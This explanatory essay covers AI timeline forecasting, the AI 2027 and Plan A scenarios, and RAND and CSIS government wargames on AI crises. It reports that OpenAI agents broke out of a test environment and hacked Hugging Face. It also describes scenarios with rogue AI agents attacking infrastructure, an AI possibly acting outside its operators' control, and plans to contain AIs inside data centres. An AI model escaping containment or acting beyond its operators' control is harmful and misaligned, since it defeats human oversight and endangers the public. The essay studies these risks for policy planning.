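The players can still move a date by changing what AI developers have to work with. They can steal a model, destroy data centres in a war, put in more money and chips, or agree to pause. In the scenario, for example, the White House draws up a plan to take the data centres of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. A war over Taiwan could instead reduce the computing power available to American developers, because the island's chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80 per cent of American AI chips.

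In the more hopeful ending of AI 2027, American cyberattacks, and the precautions China takes against them, slow the leading Chinese project, DeepCent, by about 25 per cent. At that pace, four months of work would take about 5.3 months (4 ÷ 0.75). In a game that used this figure, the person playing the President would decide whether to attack, but the size of the slowdown would still come from the forecasters' estimate.

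### Checking the dates against events

Testing the pace of AI 2027 requires comparing its dated predictions with what happened. Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of its authors, included many measurable ones in notes to the scenario. They predicted that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. OpenAI's agent Operator had scored 38 per cent, and a typical skilled non-expert scores about 70. They also predicted 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. For early 2026, they predicted 80 per cent on OSWorld and 85 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that take top professional teams four hours.

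A simple way to grade such a prediction is to divide the time the forecast allowed by the time the improvement took. If a forecast allows six months for an AI score to rise from 38 to 65 per cent, and the rise takes eight, progress has run at 75 per cent of the predicted pace. A grader can repeat this for each measure and average the results, though the average depends on how the measures are weighted.

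The measures themselves can be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reported that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that scored below 85 per cent might therefore have been better at programming than its score indicated.

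Business predictions avoid this problem but raise others. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI companies' revenues to triple during 2025 and annual spending on data centres to double to $400 billion. Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Mint reported in *Big Tech's spending spree is about far more than capex* (2026) that the four largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025. Both figures fit the scenario, though OpenAI is only one company and the investment total includes more than data centres. They are also better evidence of investors' and customers' confidence than of whether AI can automate research.

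The most relevant measure for the March 2027 date is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, METR had found that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. AI 2027 argued that if the trend kept accelerating, AI could by March 2027 succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person years.

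That argument depends on the acceleration. Suppose AI could already handle one-hour tasks in April 2025, and count a working year as 2,000 hours. Going from one hour to 2,000 takes about 11 doublings, or 44 months at four months each. Only 23 months separated the scenario's publication from March 2027, so the doubling time would have to average about two months.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead returned to this trend in April 2026, a year after AI 2027 was published. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave a shorter doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent. The figure in the *Update* roughly matches the trend AI 2027 started from, without the further acceleration that the scenario needs. METR's figure leaves more room for that acceleration,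 but is still longer than two months. METR also warned in May that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so this method can't yet follow the trend from there to tasks that take years.

A clear miss in March 2027 would not settle how good the forecast was, because the scenario shows roughly the authors' mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario came out. In July 2025, the team changed its forecasting model, which moved the median a year and a half later but kept 2027 as a serious possibility. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance expects to be wrong four times out of five, so graders learn more from many short-range predictions than from one date.

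The organisers could keep the same starting position and change only the year the superhuman coder arrives, to 2030. The players would still face a stolen model and accelerating research, but under a different US President and perhaps against a China that makes its own advanced chips. Comparing their decisions with those made in the 2027 sessions would show how much the results depend on the date.

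## How is a written scenario red-teamed?

A written plan faces no opposing players, so its reviewers have to find the weak points themselves. The AI Futures Project calls its method for doing this scenario scrutiny, and has applied it to its own largest proposal, AI 2040: Plan A. In that scenario, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow AI down.

### The procedure

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* presents the method as a handful of questions. In practice, a review would go roughly like this:

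1. Write a story in which the proposal makes the world better, with dates and named actors.
2. After each event, ask what happens next.
3. Ask whether any actor is ignoring an obvious way to serve its own interests.
4. Change one assumption at a time and follow the consequences.
5. Revise the proposal or the story, and go through it again.

Suppose someone proposes that AI companies must get a federal licence before they release a powerful model. In an invented story, Congress passes the law in January 2028. A company applies in March with a model that does AI research about as well as its own staff, and the examiners take five months. During that time the company can't sell the model, but it can still use it, so it sets thousands of copies to work on a successor. When the licence arrives in August, the company already has a much stronger model that no examiner has seen. The proposer had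 assumed that a company without a licence would wait.

The reviewer then varies the assumptions one at a time, because changing two at once would make it harder to tell which mattered. If the examination takes three weeks, the company gains much less from working in the meantime. If it takes five months and a Chinese company is two months behind, the American company will ask for an exemption, and the President will be tempted to grant one. The revised proposal requires companies to get a licence before they use a model internally, and the reviewer restarts the story from January.

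A plan that survives all this has only met a minimum standard. The essay compares it to a builder's bid for a contract. The client asks for blueprints and structural calculations because they expose bad bids, but supplying them isn't enough to win the job. Failure is more informative than success, because if supporters can't write any plausible story in which their proposal solves the hard problems, they have good reason to doubt it.

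The method suits grand plans better than small measures, which may be worthwhile even if they don't change the ending. To test a small measure, the essay suggests adding it to the future the writer already expects. If nothing changes, the writer looks for a future in which the measure would matter, then asks how likely that future is and how much of the original story had to change to reach it.

### What the questions can catch

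Some proposals turn out to appeal to values without offering a plan. To describe the first year of a project for "democratic, multinational development of AGI", for example, a writer must decide which countries vote, where the computers are located and what happens when a member leaves. Trying to fill in these details quickly shows supporters whether they have thought the proposal through.

Bad analogies are harder to notice because the history behind them is often accurate. For example, workers displaced by earlier machines eventually found other jobs, so governments might plan to retrain people whom AGI replaces. But AGI could also do the office jobs those people retrain for. If they take manual jobs instead, the writer has to say how many there are and how soon automated researchers will build robots that can do them too.

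Many American proposals for beating China to AGI include little about what to do afterwards. The essay quotes the writer Gwern, who imagines that the United States wins and China responds with a crash programme that will catch up in a year. The President could use that year to sabotage the Chinese programme by hacking, seek a UN ban on rival AGIs, or sell China a licence. He could also do nothing and enjoy the economic growth until the Chinese systems arrive. Each choice leads to a different future, and the goal of winning the race doesn't determine which one he should make.

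Optimistic assumptions often require someone to ignore an incentive. For example, two countries that would otherwise race to AGI will probably keep looking for ways out of a treaty after they sign it, so it is optimistic to assume that they will stop looking. Other optimistic assumptions concern facts the writer can't know, such as whether the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator, or whether AI will take longer than expected and give China time to build its own chip industry.

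A policy can also work as intended but miss the main problem. The essay's example is legal liability for harm caused by AI, applied to the events of AI 2027. OpenBrain is using a model, Agent-4, to speed up its research fiftyfold, and doesn't know whether the model is aligned. Its Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain can continue and risk losing control of the model, or stop and lose its lead. The threat of a lawsuit may have prevented a risky product launch earlier, but it has little influence on this decision.

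Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI can reply that in their scenario the courts still function and liability does deter companies. The essay accepts this, so the remaining disagreement is about which future is more likely. That question is easier to argue about than whether liability is good policy in general.

### A pause without inspectors

The remaining weakness is inconsistency, and the authors found a serious case in their own draft. They wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. A robust agreement would need technology that let each government verify that the other had stopped, but much of the technology the story relied on didn't exist.

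The authors added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines. Writing the story also changed the policies they recommend today. For example, if a pause has to begin in 2029 and the equipment takes two years to develop, the work must start by 2027.

The authors expect development to take one to two years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the scenario. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

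That is cheap for an arms control system, but the field working on it is "still tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding", according to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an appeal for more such work. The critic Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment rates core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

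This is the most concrete success the authors report for the method, but it is a single case described by the method's inventors. An experienced arms control negotiator might have raised the same problem in the first meeting.

### Plan A, step by step

Thomas Larsen led the Plan A project, and *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists his five co-authors as Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls Plan A a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

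The story begins slowly. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and AI dominates the presidential election of 2028. The winner then has to choose a strategy. Kokotajlo described five options to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in August 2026:

| Option | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| Plan D | Races to superintelligence as fast as possible |
| Plan C | Slows down by a few months, while keeping a lead over China |
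| Plan B | Slows down and also holds China back, by export controls, sabotage or military strikes |
| Plan A | Makes a deal with China under which AI advances slowly and in the open |
| Plan S | Makes a deal with China to shut frontier development down |

In *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the President chooses Plan A and China agrees. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months during 2029. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. Inspectors trace existing chips through sales records and the huge power demands of large data centres. This would find an estimated 98.5 per cent of them.

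The chips go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's work. Some centres only serve customers. Slow connections between their chips make them very inefficient for training new models, and customers' conversations stay as private as they are now. Research and training take place in other centres, which publish what they do. This policy, called total research transparency, lets each government see whether the other is cheating and lets outside scientists judge whether a model is safe.

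In the early 2030s, companies start training stronger models again, under a capability limit that both countries raise together. They stop in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside data centres that they can't leave. The economy roughly doubles each year, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, so the government pays everyone a dividend. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people still run day-to-day policy.

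The authors give two reasons not to stop altogether and take fifty years. First, they expect any treaty to break down eventually and would rather finish the work while it holds. Second, China might have hidden the missing 1.5 per cent of chips. They calculate that a secret project of that size would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage, and a fifty-year pause would give it that time.

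The plan assumes that AI progresses fast enough to make superintelligence possible by 2030, that the monitoring equipment works, and that guards can contain AIs as capable as top experts. It also simply assumes that the United States makes good choices, while all other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart the Americans when that benefits them. The test of whether each actor is following its incentives therefore leaves out the United States, the country that has to make the first move.

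Plan A's authors are open about how much could go wrong. Rodriguez and Cox report their odds of Plan A or something like it happening as 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does happen. Friedman cites the authors' estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years, which is about 6 per cent a year if the risk is constant.

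### Could a president do this?

Friedman argues that Plan A depends on powers that no American president has. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres. Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear property and constitutional claims, states influence power and construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Yet the scenario goes from immature prototypes to accounting for nearly all of the world's AI chips in about three years.

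A reviewer can write this objection as a scenario. Suppose the President orders companies to publish their research in March 2029. One company sues in April, arguing that the government is taking its trade secrets without compensation, and a judge blocks the order in May. The Chinese inspectors due in June then have nothing to inspect. Beijing has to decide whether the President is unable to deliver or is using the court as an excuse to keep racing. Plan A would need a response to each month's events.

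The authors mainly reply that they were describing what the government should do. Alexander recalls Kokotajlo calling the plan a floor, meaning that anyone with a different proposal should be able to say where it leads and why that is better. In a follow-up, *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the authors calls domestic governance an area where they are "especially uncertain" and asks others to work on it. Someone replying in the discussion there concedes that the plan probably won't happen, because it depends on the US government changing course, but still favours pitching it to the Trump administration and its successors.

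This reply addresses the charge of bad forecasting, but Friedman's criticism is narrower. He says a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. He is right about that part of the plan. The story can test whether the agreement would hold together once the US government wanted it, but it can't show how the government would come to want the agreement or whether the courts would let the government act.

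Kokotajlo has since told Lawfare that he regretted a story in which almost nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. A domestic law would give the President some of the authority that Friedman finds missing. Because Chinese developers build heavily on American research, slowing the American industry would also slow China.

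Friedman would go further and replace the grand bargain with smaller steps, such as limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, backed by legislation that can survive a change of leader. These steps would be easier to start, but if superintelligence is due in 2030, there may not be time to build on them, so part of this disagreement is about the timeline.

### Would the government take the companies instead?

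A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement points out that the President's list of options leaves out nationalising the AI companies. Voters distrust the companies, and both candidates are looking for dramatic proposals. The reader cites past nationalisations and the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, and asks why any president would leave superintelligence in private hands if the public believes it is coming and is dangerous.

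Kokotajlo does worry about nationalisation. He told Lawfare that several AI companies in one country are "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could seize them all and leave one man in control of every advanced AI. Under Plan A, published research helps companies in other countries catch up, so no single government can seize every advanced AI. But that protection takes years to develop, and the reader is asking about 2029. One version worth writing would have the President nationalise the companies in the spring and then call Beijing. He would face fewer lawsuits from the companies about inspections, but he would have much more power at home than the authors want anyone to have.

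The companies will probably resist both outcomes. *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1's reader's guide to the scenario, quotes the scenario's authors as expecting "strong opposition to Plan A from the leading AI companies". According to the guide, they don't pursue the point because their story assumes that America chooses well. After the scenario was published, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI down. Kokotajlo was encouraged that OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. But a company gives up much less by supporting a power that the government might use one day than by publishing its research.

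Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects to the monitoring of chips. He says the proposed restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and privacy. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies with a story about a Washington insider who proposed what he considered ordinary regulation. People in Silicon Valley told him that only a world dictatorship could enforce it. The plan covers large computing clusters and doesn't monitor private conversations, which limits the danger, but it would still raise many legal questions for American courts.

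### Leaders who don't follow the national interest

The equilibrium test assumes that leaders act on their incentives, or that the writer can explain why they don't. The reader who raised nationalisation is doubtful that American presidents even connect AI with China. This reader argues that the United States has gone to war with Iran and intervened in Venezuela even though China is its most important foreign policy challenge. The commenter on the scrutiny essay who cited Trump's tariffs gives a smaller example. If Xi Jinping insulted the American president on television, neither country's interests would change, but American policy might.

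Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who collected the objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies that politics often looks hopeless until a crisis. In January 2020, almost nobody would have predicted that the Trump administration would send out trillions of dollars in Covid relief. Peace agreements also often contain concessions that seemed impossible until both sides signed. It is therefore unwise to dismiss Plan A as too strange. But a frightened government could just as well attack China's data centres or nationalise OpenAI, so the argument is a reason to consider every dramatic option more likely, not only Plan A.

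Whether China would agree to the deal is also in dispute. The authors argue that China is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. Friedman answers that the terms that would attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, would be hard for Washington to accept. If the deal instead preserved the American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Chinese leaders might also understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to foreign inspections.

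Kokotajlo argues in his interview with Rodriguez that the leading country has its own reasons to slow down. A nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to turn on its owner, and a president can't use one to become dictator at home, but both could happen with superintelligence. So a deal to slow down depends on whether American leaders fear their own AI more than a Chinese one. If they don't, no inspection system will persuade them to give up the lead.

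### What if the deal breaks down?

A 48 per cent chance of failure in ten years is too high for reviewers to treat collapse as a remote possibility. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the new data centres "dry tinder" because they would make a renewed race much faster. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times as much computing power makes AI research three times faster, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times faster. By that estimate, if the last stretch to superintelligence would have taken a year in 2029, it would take about five weeks with a hundred times the chips.

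The proposal would therefore let both governments destroy the new data centres. Each centre would have a kill switch. As a cruder safeguard, China would build its centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival's army could easily reach them. If that army attacked, the owner would destroy its own chips rather than let them be captured.

Friedman thinks this could make a crisis worse. Countries hide their nuclear missiles in submarines so that nobody gains by striking first, whereas these data centres would be exposed and extremely valuable. A government that expected to lose its chips might act early, or respond to a false alarm. He and others also doubt that Canada would agree to host them. Without the kill switches and the exposed sites, Davidson's problem returns, so the plan would need either fewer data centres or good reason to believe that both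 sides would stay calm. *Additional research for Plan A* raises the option of fewer data centres, in a version that limits AI mainly by limiting chips.

### From a review to a timeline

A review can also change a forecast. In an invented example, a forecaster extends current trends, without allowing for what governments might do, and gets 1 January 2031 as the expected date of AGI. Reviewers then raise two possibilities: the United States and China might agree on a pause that delays AGI by 18 months, or the American government might pool AI companies' chips and bring AGI forward by 4 months. The forecaster gives the pause a 20 per cent chance and the pooling 25 per cent.

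| Possibility | Calculation | Effect on the expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.20 × 18 months | 3.6 months later |
| Acceleration | 0.25 × 4 months | 1.0 month earlier |
| Both together | 3.6 − 1.0 | 2.6 months later |

The new expected date, around 20 March 2031, is an average over the possible outcomes. If the two events can't both happen, there is a 55 per cent chance that neither does, and no outcome delays AGI by exactly 2.6 months. A forecaster should publish the separate possibilities with the average, because someone planning a safety project would want to know about a one-in-five chance of an extra year and a half.

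These probabilities come from judgement. If 4 out of 20 wargames ended in a pause, the forecaster could not take 20 per cent as the chance of a real one, because the organisers chose where the games began and who played the President. The forecaster might instead split the question into parts and estimate a 50 per cent chance that the President wants a pause, an 80 per cent chance that China then accepts, and a 50 per cent chance that the verification equipment is ready, which multiply to 20 per cent.

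Splitting the calculation into steps shows where a review could change the answer. If the reviewers find that hardly anyone is building the equipment, and the forecaster cuts the last estimate to 25 per cent, the chance of a pause falls to 10 per cent. Its contribution then falls to 1.8 months, and the net delay falls from 2.6 months to 0.8. Timing also matters, since a pause in 2029 can't delay an AGI that arrived in 2028. If the original forecast already allowed for government action, adding the delay would count that action twice.

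Kokotajlo made a real update of this kind after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He raised his probability of Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and cut Plan D, the unrestrained race, from 30 to 20. Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years in the scenario, so the three-point increase alone would move the expected date by 3.6 months (0.03 × 120 months), as much as the whole pause in the invented example. An unlikely but very long delay can therefore change an average date a lot, and the average is only as reliable as the guess behind it.

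### Costs of the method

Writing a detailed scenario can make its author too confident. For example, a writer might work out the negotiations month by month, skip over how the Senate comes to agree, and still feel that the whole plan is clearer. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges this risk and recommends outside reviewers, who are more likely to notice what was skipped. It argues that abstract proposals leave even more confusion.

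Vivid stories also seem more likely than they are, because people judge an event more probable when they can easily imagine it. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic. Extra detail makes a story easier to picture, but it also lowers the chance that the whole story will come true. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent.

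Anchoring on one story is perhaps the biggest risk, according to the essay. A team that has spent a year on a world where superintelligence is due in 2030 may neglect policies for a world where it is due in 2045. Plan A's default date is deliberately different from AI 2027's, and the follow-up includes a request for rival scenarios, including versions of Plan A with changed assumptions. A policy is more trustworthy if it works in several scenarios, not only in the one written to recommend it.

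Readers may have trouble telling what a scenario's authors predict from what they hope for. Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped critique Plan A during its development, made this complaint in his essay *Selective Optimism*. When China signs the treaty, for example, readers may not know whether the authors expect Beijing to do that or want it to. Larsen pointed him to a supplement that separates the two, but many people will read only the story, and some won't read even that. hardlyworking1 wrote the guide because the authors had declined to provide a summary, and Mowshowitz predicted that most people would reduce the plan to a few sentences about slowing down and making a deal with China.

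Kokotajlo wants governments to go beyond written scrutiny and have opponents play against their AI plans, as armed forces do. His example is the Battle of Midway in 1942. By his account, the Japanese navy rehearsed its plan in a wargame, and the officer playing the Americans placed his fleet to the north and destroyed the Japanese carriers. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the real Americans didn't know about the attack, but the Americans did know and had their fleet waiting.

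## What happens when officials rehearse an AI crisis?

Officials already rehearse AI crises, but usually without the opponent Kokotajlo wants them to face. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, officials and AI experts simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the US National Security Council that advises the President in an emergency.

### A two-hour meeting

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe the format in detail. Between 10 and 16 people play the members of the committee, and they need no preparation. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. A session goes like this:

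1. An expert briefs the committee on the crisis, using invented intelligence reports and public information, and answers questions.
2. The players discuss what the United States should try to achieve, weigh the options that their staffs present, and recommend a course to the President.
3. The expert returns with new information, which usually makes the crisis worse.
4. The players advise the President again and reconsider their first recommendation. Some groups also work backwards and discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

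The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. Players can't assume, for example, that the government will have secured the power grid by then.

A notetaker records the questions the players' advice depended on, and the capabilities and prewritten response plans ("playbooks") they wished they had. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs. They expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises and incidents, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to settle everything in advance. If they are right, it is much better to discover a missing plan in a two-hour meeting than in an emergency.

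The method is older than the current interest in AI. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers used "The Day After . . ." exercises to study nuclear proliferation before applying them to attacks on information systems.

### Advice without an opponent's reply

In Intelligence Rising, a team that blockades an island must respond to the other teams' next moves. In RAND's format, nobody plays China or the AI, and the researchers write both briefings beforehand. A committee that recommends disconnecting data centres therefore hears much the same bad news in the second turn as one that recommends a military response.

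This makes the runs easier to compare, since each group reacts to nearly the same events. It also lets busy officials take part. But the exercise shows only what people would advise, not where that advice would lead. Suppose a committee recommends sending warships towards Taiwan. In a multi-turn game, the person playing China might back down, send ships of its own or seize an island, and the Americans would have to respond. In this exercise, the players face no consequences for a reckless recommendation, and the race behaviour seen in longer games has no time to develop.

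RAND designed another game, Tsunami, to study relations between states as they develop AGI. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes national leaders trying to bring AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems.

The Washington think tank CSIS has tried using an AI as the opponent. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which members of two U.S. House committees played the American side. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. This gives legislators an adversary without requiring a China expert to play it. However, past operations may be a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would do if they thought the United States was about to build AGI.

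### How many exercises?

RAND's Rich Girven says the organization had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per exercise, that is an average of about 13 players each. Girven says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

The programme has since grown to "hundreds of immersive simulations", according to RAND's undated page *"Day After" AGI Games*. RAND's later reports may count some of the same games, so their totals can't simply be added together. A report on economic and social disruption and *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* each cover 26 games. Their periods overlap, and both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games from October 2025 to February 2026, some of which may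 also appear in the loss-of-control report.

### Acting before anyone knows who attacked

The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with 26 people dead in Los Angeles. A cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attacks. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

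RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in one group were officials, but another group of 12 had only one.

In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | What the players favoured | Where that leaves China |
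|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and deter further moves, for example around Taiwan | The enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | A desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | A partner the United States needs immediately |

The players thought these responses were mutually exclusive. The President would find it very hard to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait and ask Beijing to help contain an AI in the same week.

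Acting on the most likely explanation could still be a mistake. In an invented example, the committee thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China was responsible. If it was, waiting a week for better evidence does 10 units of harm. If it wasn't, confronting China does 30 units. The expected harm is 12 units from confrontation (0.4 × 30) and 6 from waiting (0.6 × 10), so the committee should wait. But if waiting would do 25 units of harm instead of 10, the expected harm from waiting is 15 units (0.6 × 25), and the committee should confront China.

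Players in all four runs worried that another attack might come while they waited, and said this uncertainty would push them to respond more aggressively. They also looked for steps that would help no matter who the attacker was, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

By the second turn, the players knew the attacker was an AI. All four groups wanted to strike back but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. All four also wanted China's help and thought the two governments should set up a private channel about rogue AI before any crisis. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but couldn't agree. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared the public would destroy equipment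 needed for the recovery.

Only one group is recorded as pointing out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications networks the government would use to coordinate its response. That problem could make most of the other proposals unworkable, so the number of groups that raised an issue is a poor measure of how much it matters.

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, summarises six sessions that RAND ran in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. In the scenario, Cyber Surprise, American intelligence learns that China has an AI called LING MAO that can find and repair weaknesses in software. The United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks as the AI repairs their weaknesses. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing,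 banks and telecommunications, and also hit Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China, but the attacker's identity stays uncertain because another state or group could be exploiting the confusion, or the AI could be acting outside its operators' control.

Many players recommended sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access before it disappeared. Others suggested trying to steal the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". The players had little reliable information about what LING MAO could do, or even how far comparable American models had progressed.

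The scenario encourages escalation. If American spies lose access to more Chinese networks each day, waiting has an obvious downside, while nobody at the table can retaliate. A useful variation would keep the attacks but let the spies retain their access. If players still recommended sabotage, fear of Chinese AI would be a better explanation than the pressure to act before access was lost.

Attribution can be difficult even when the players know that China is involved. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China runs an influence campaign among Americans who are angry about AI taking jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to separate genuine protest from foreign interference in time to respond. Treating every protester as a Chinese agent could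 increase the distrust that made the campaign effective. The players also noted that state and local officials might face the trouble first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

### The first country to AGI

Two Moonshots begins with a report that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support. Over six runs, Predd and colleagues found that players wanted a way to check both claims. They often favoured investing in American AI and relaxing energy regulation, and some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

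The players disagreed about what would happen if China built AGI first. Those who believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage over its rivals more seriously considered options that would help American developers, even ones that could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about AI endangering humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

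The participants' definitions of AGI affected how much time they thought they had. If AGI means an AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person, a government might have months or years to adapt to the company's announcement. If the definition emphasises an AI's ability to improve rapidly to superhuman levels, the government might have weeks. Two advisers could believe the same test results and disagree about whether there is an emergency, without noticing that they mean different things by AGI.

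Players who believed in a lasting advantage wanted faster and more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. For example, the President might promise a company public money before Congress had approved it, or hand over classified data before anyone had reviewed the company's security. If the company's claim was exaggerated, the government would have weakened its safeguards for an AI that didn't justify it. The players wanted a quick technical test because a reliable one could show whether there was any reason to hurry.

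In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the expectation of a lasting advantage is itself dangerous because it encourages an all-out race. Drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, they recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. Applied to Cyber Surprise, their advice would mean investing in networks that keep working after an attack, so that losing access to Chinese systems would be less frightening. The strategy would help less if AGI gave its owner an overwhelming advantage within weeks, and the exercises can't show whether AGI would do that.

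### Missing tools and missing plans

Almost every RAND report finds that the government lacks capabilities and playbooks. The format makes this result likely, because notetakers look for capabilities and plans that players want, and the scenarios are so severe that existing ones are not enough. Readers can learn more by asking which tools the players chose, and whether those tools would help if some of their assumptions were wrong.

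In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down only the machines at risk. To do that, the government would need to know which robots and vehicles were in use and which were vulnerable, and would need cooperation from manufacturers, some of them abroad. A remote off switch might fail if the AI already controlled the machine, so some players proposed building physical switches into the equipment. Two groups discussed civil rights and security concerns about putting such switches in so many products. The switches might also attract hackers.

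*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them, and about what should trigger retaliation.

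They nevertheless gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This would be useful whichever side is right, because detecting an unusual outbreak early also helps against a natural virus. Restricting AI models is riskier, since it could slow scientific research and might do little against a group that already has a suitable model.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members dealing with criminals who were carrying out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had funded. Acting against the company that made FlowGPT meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product, and the officials had only the company's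 own account of how dangerous it was.

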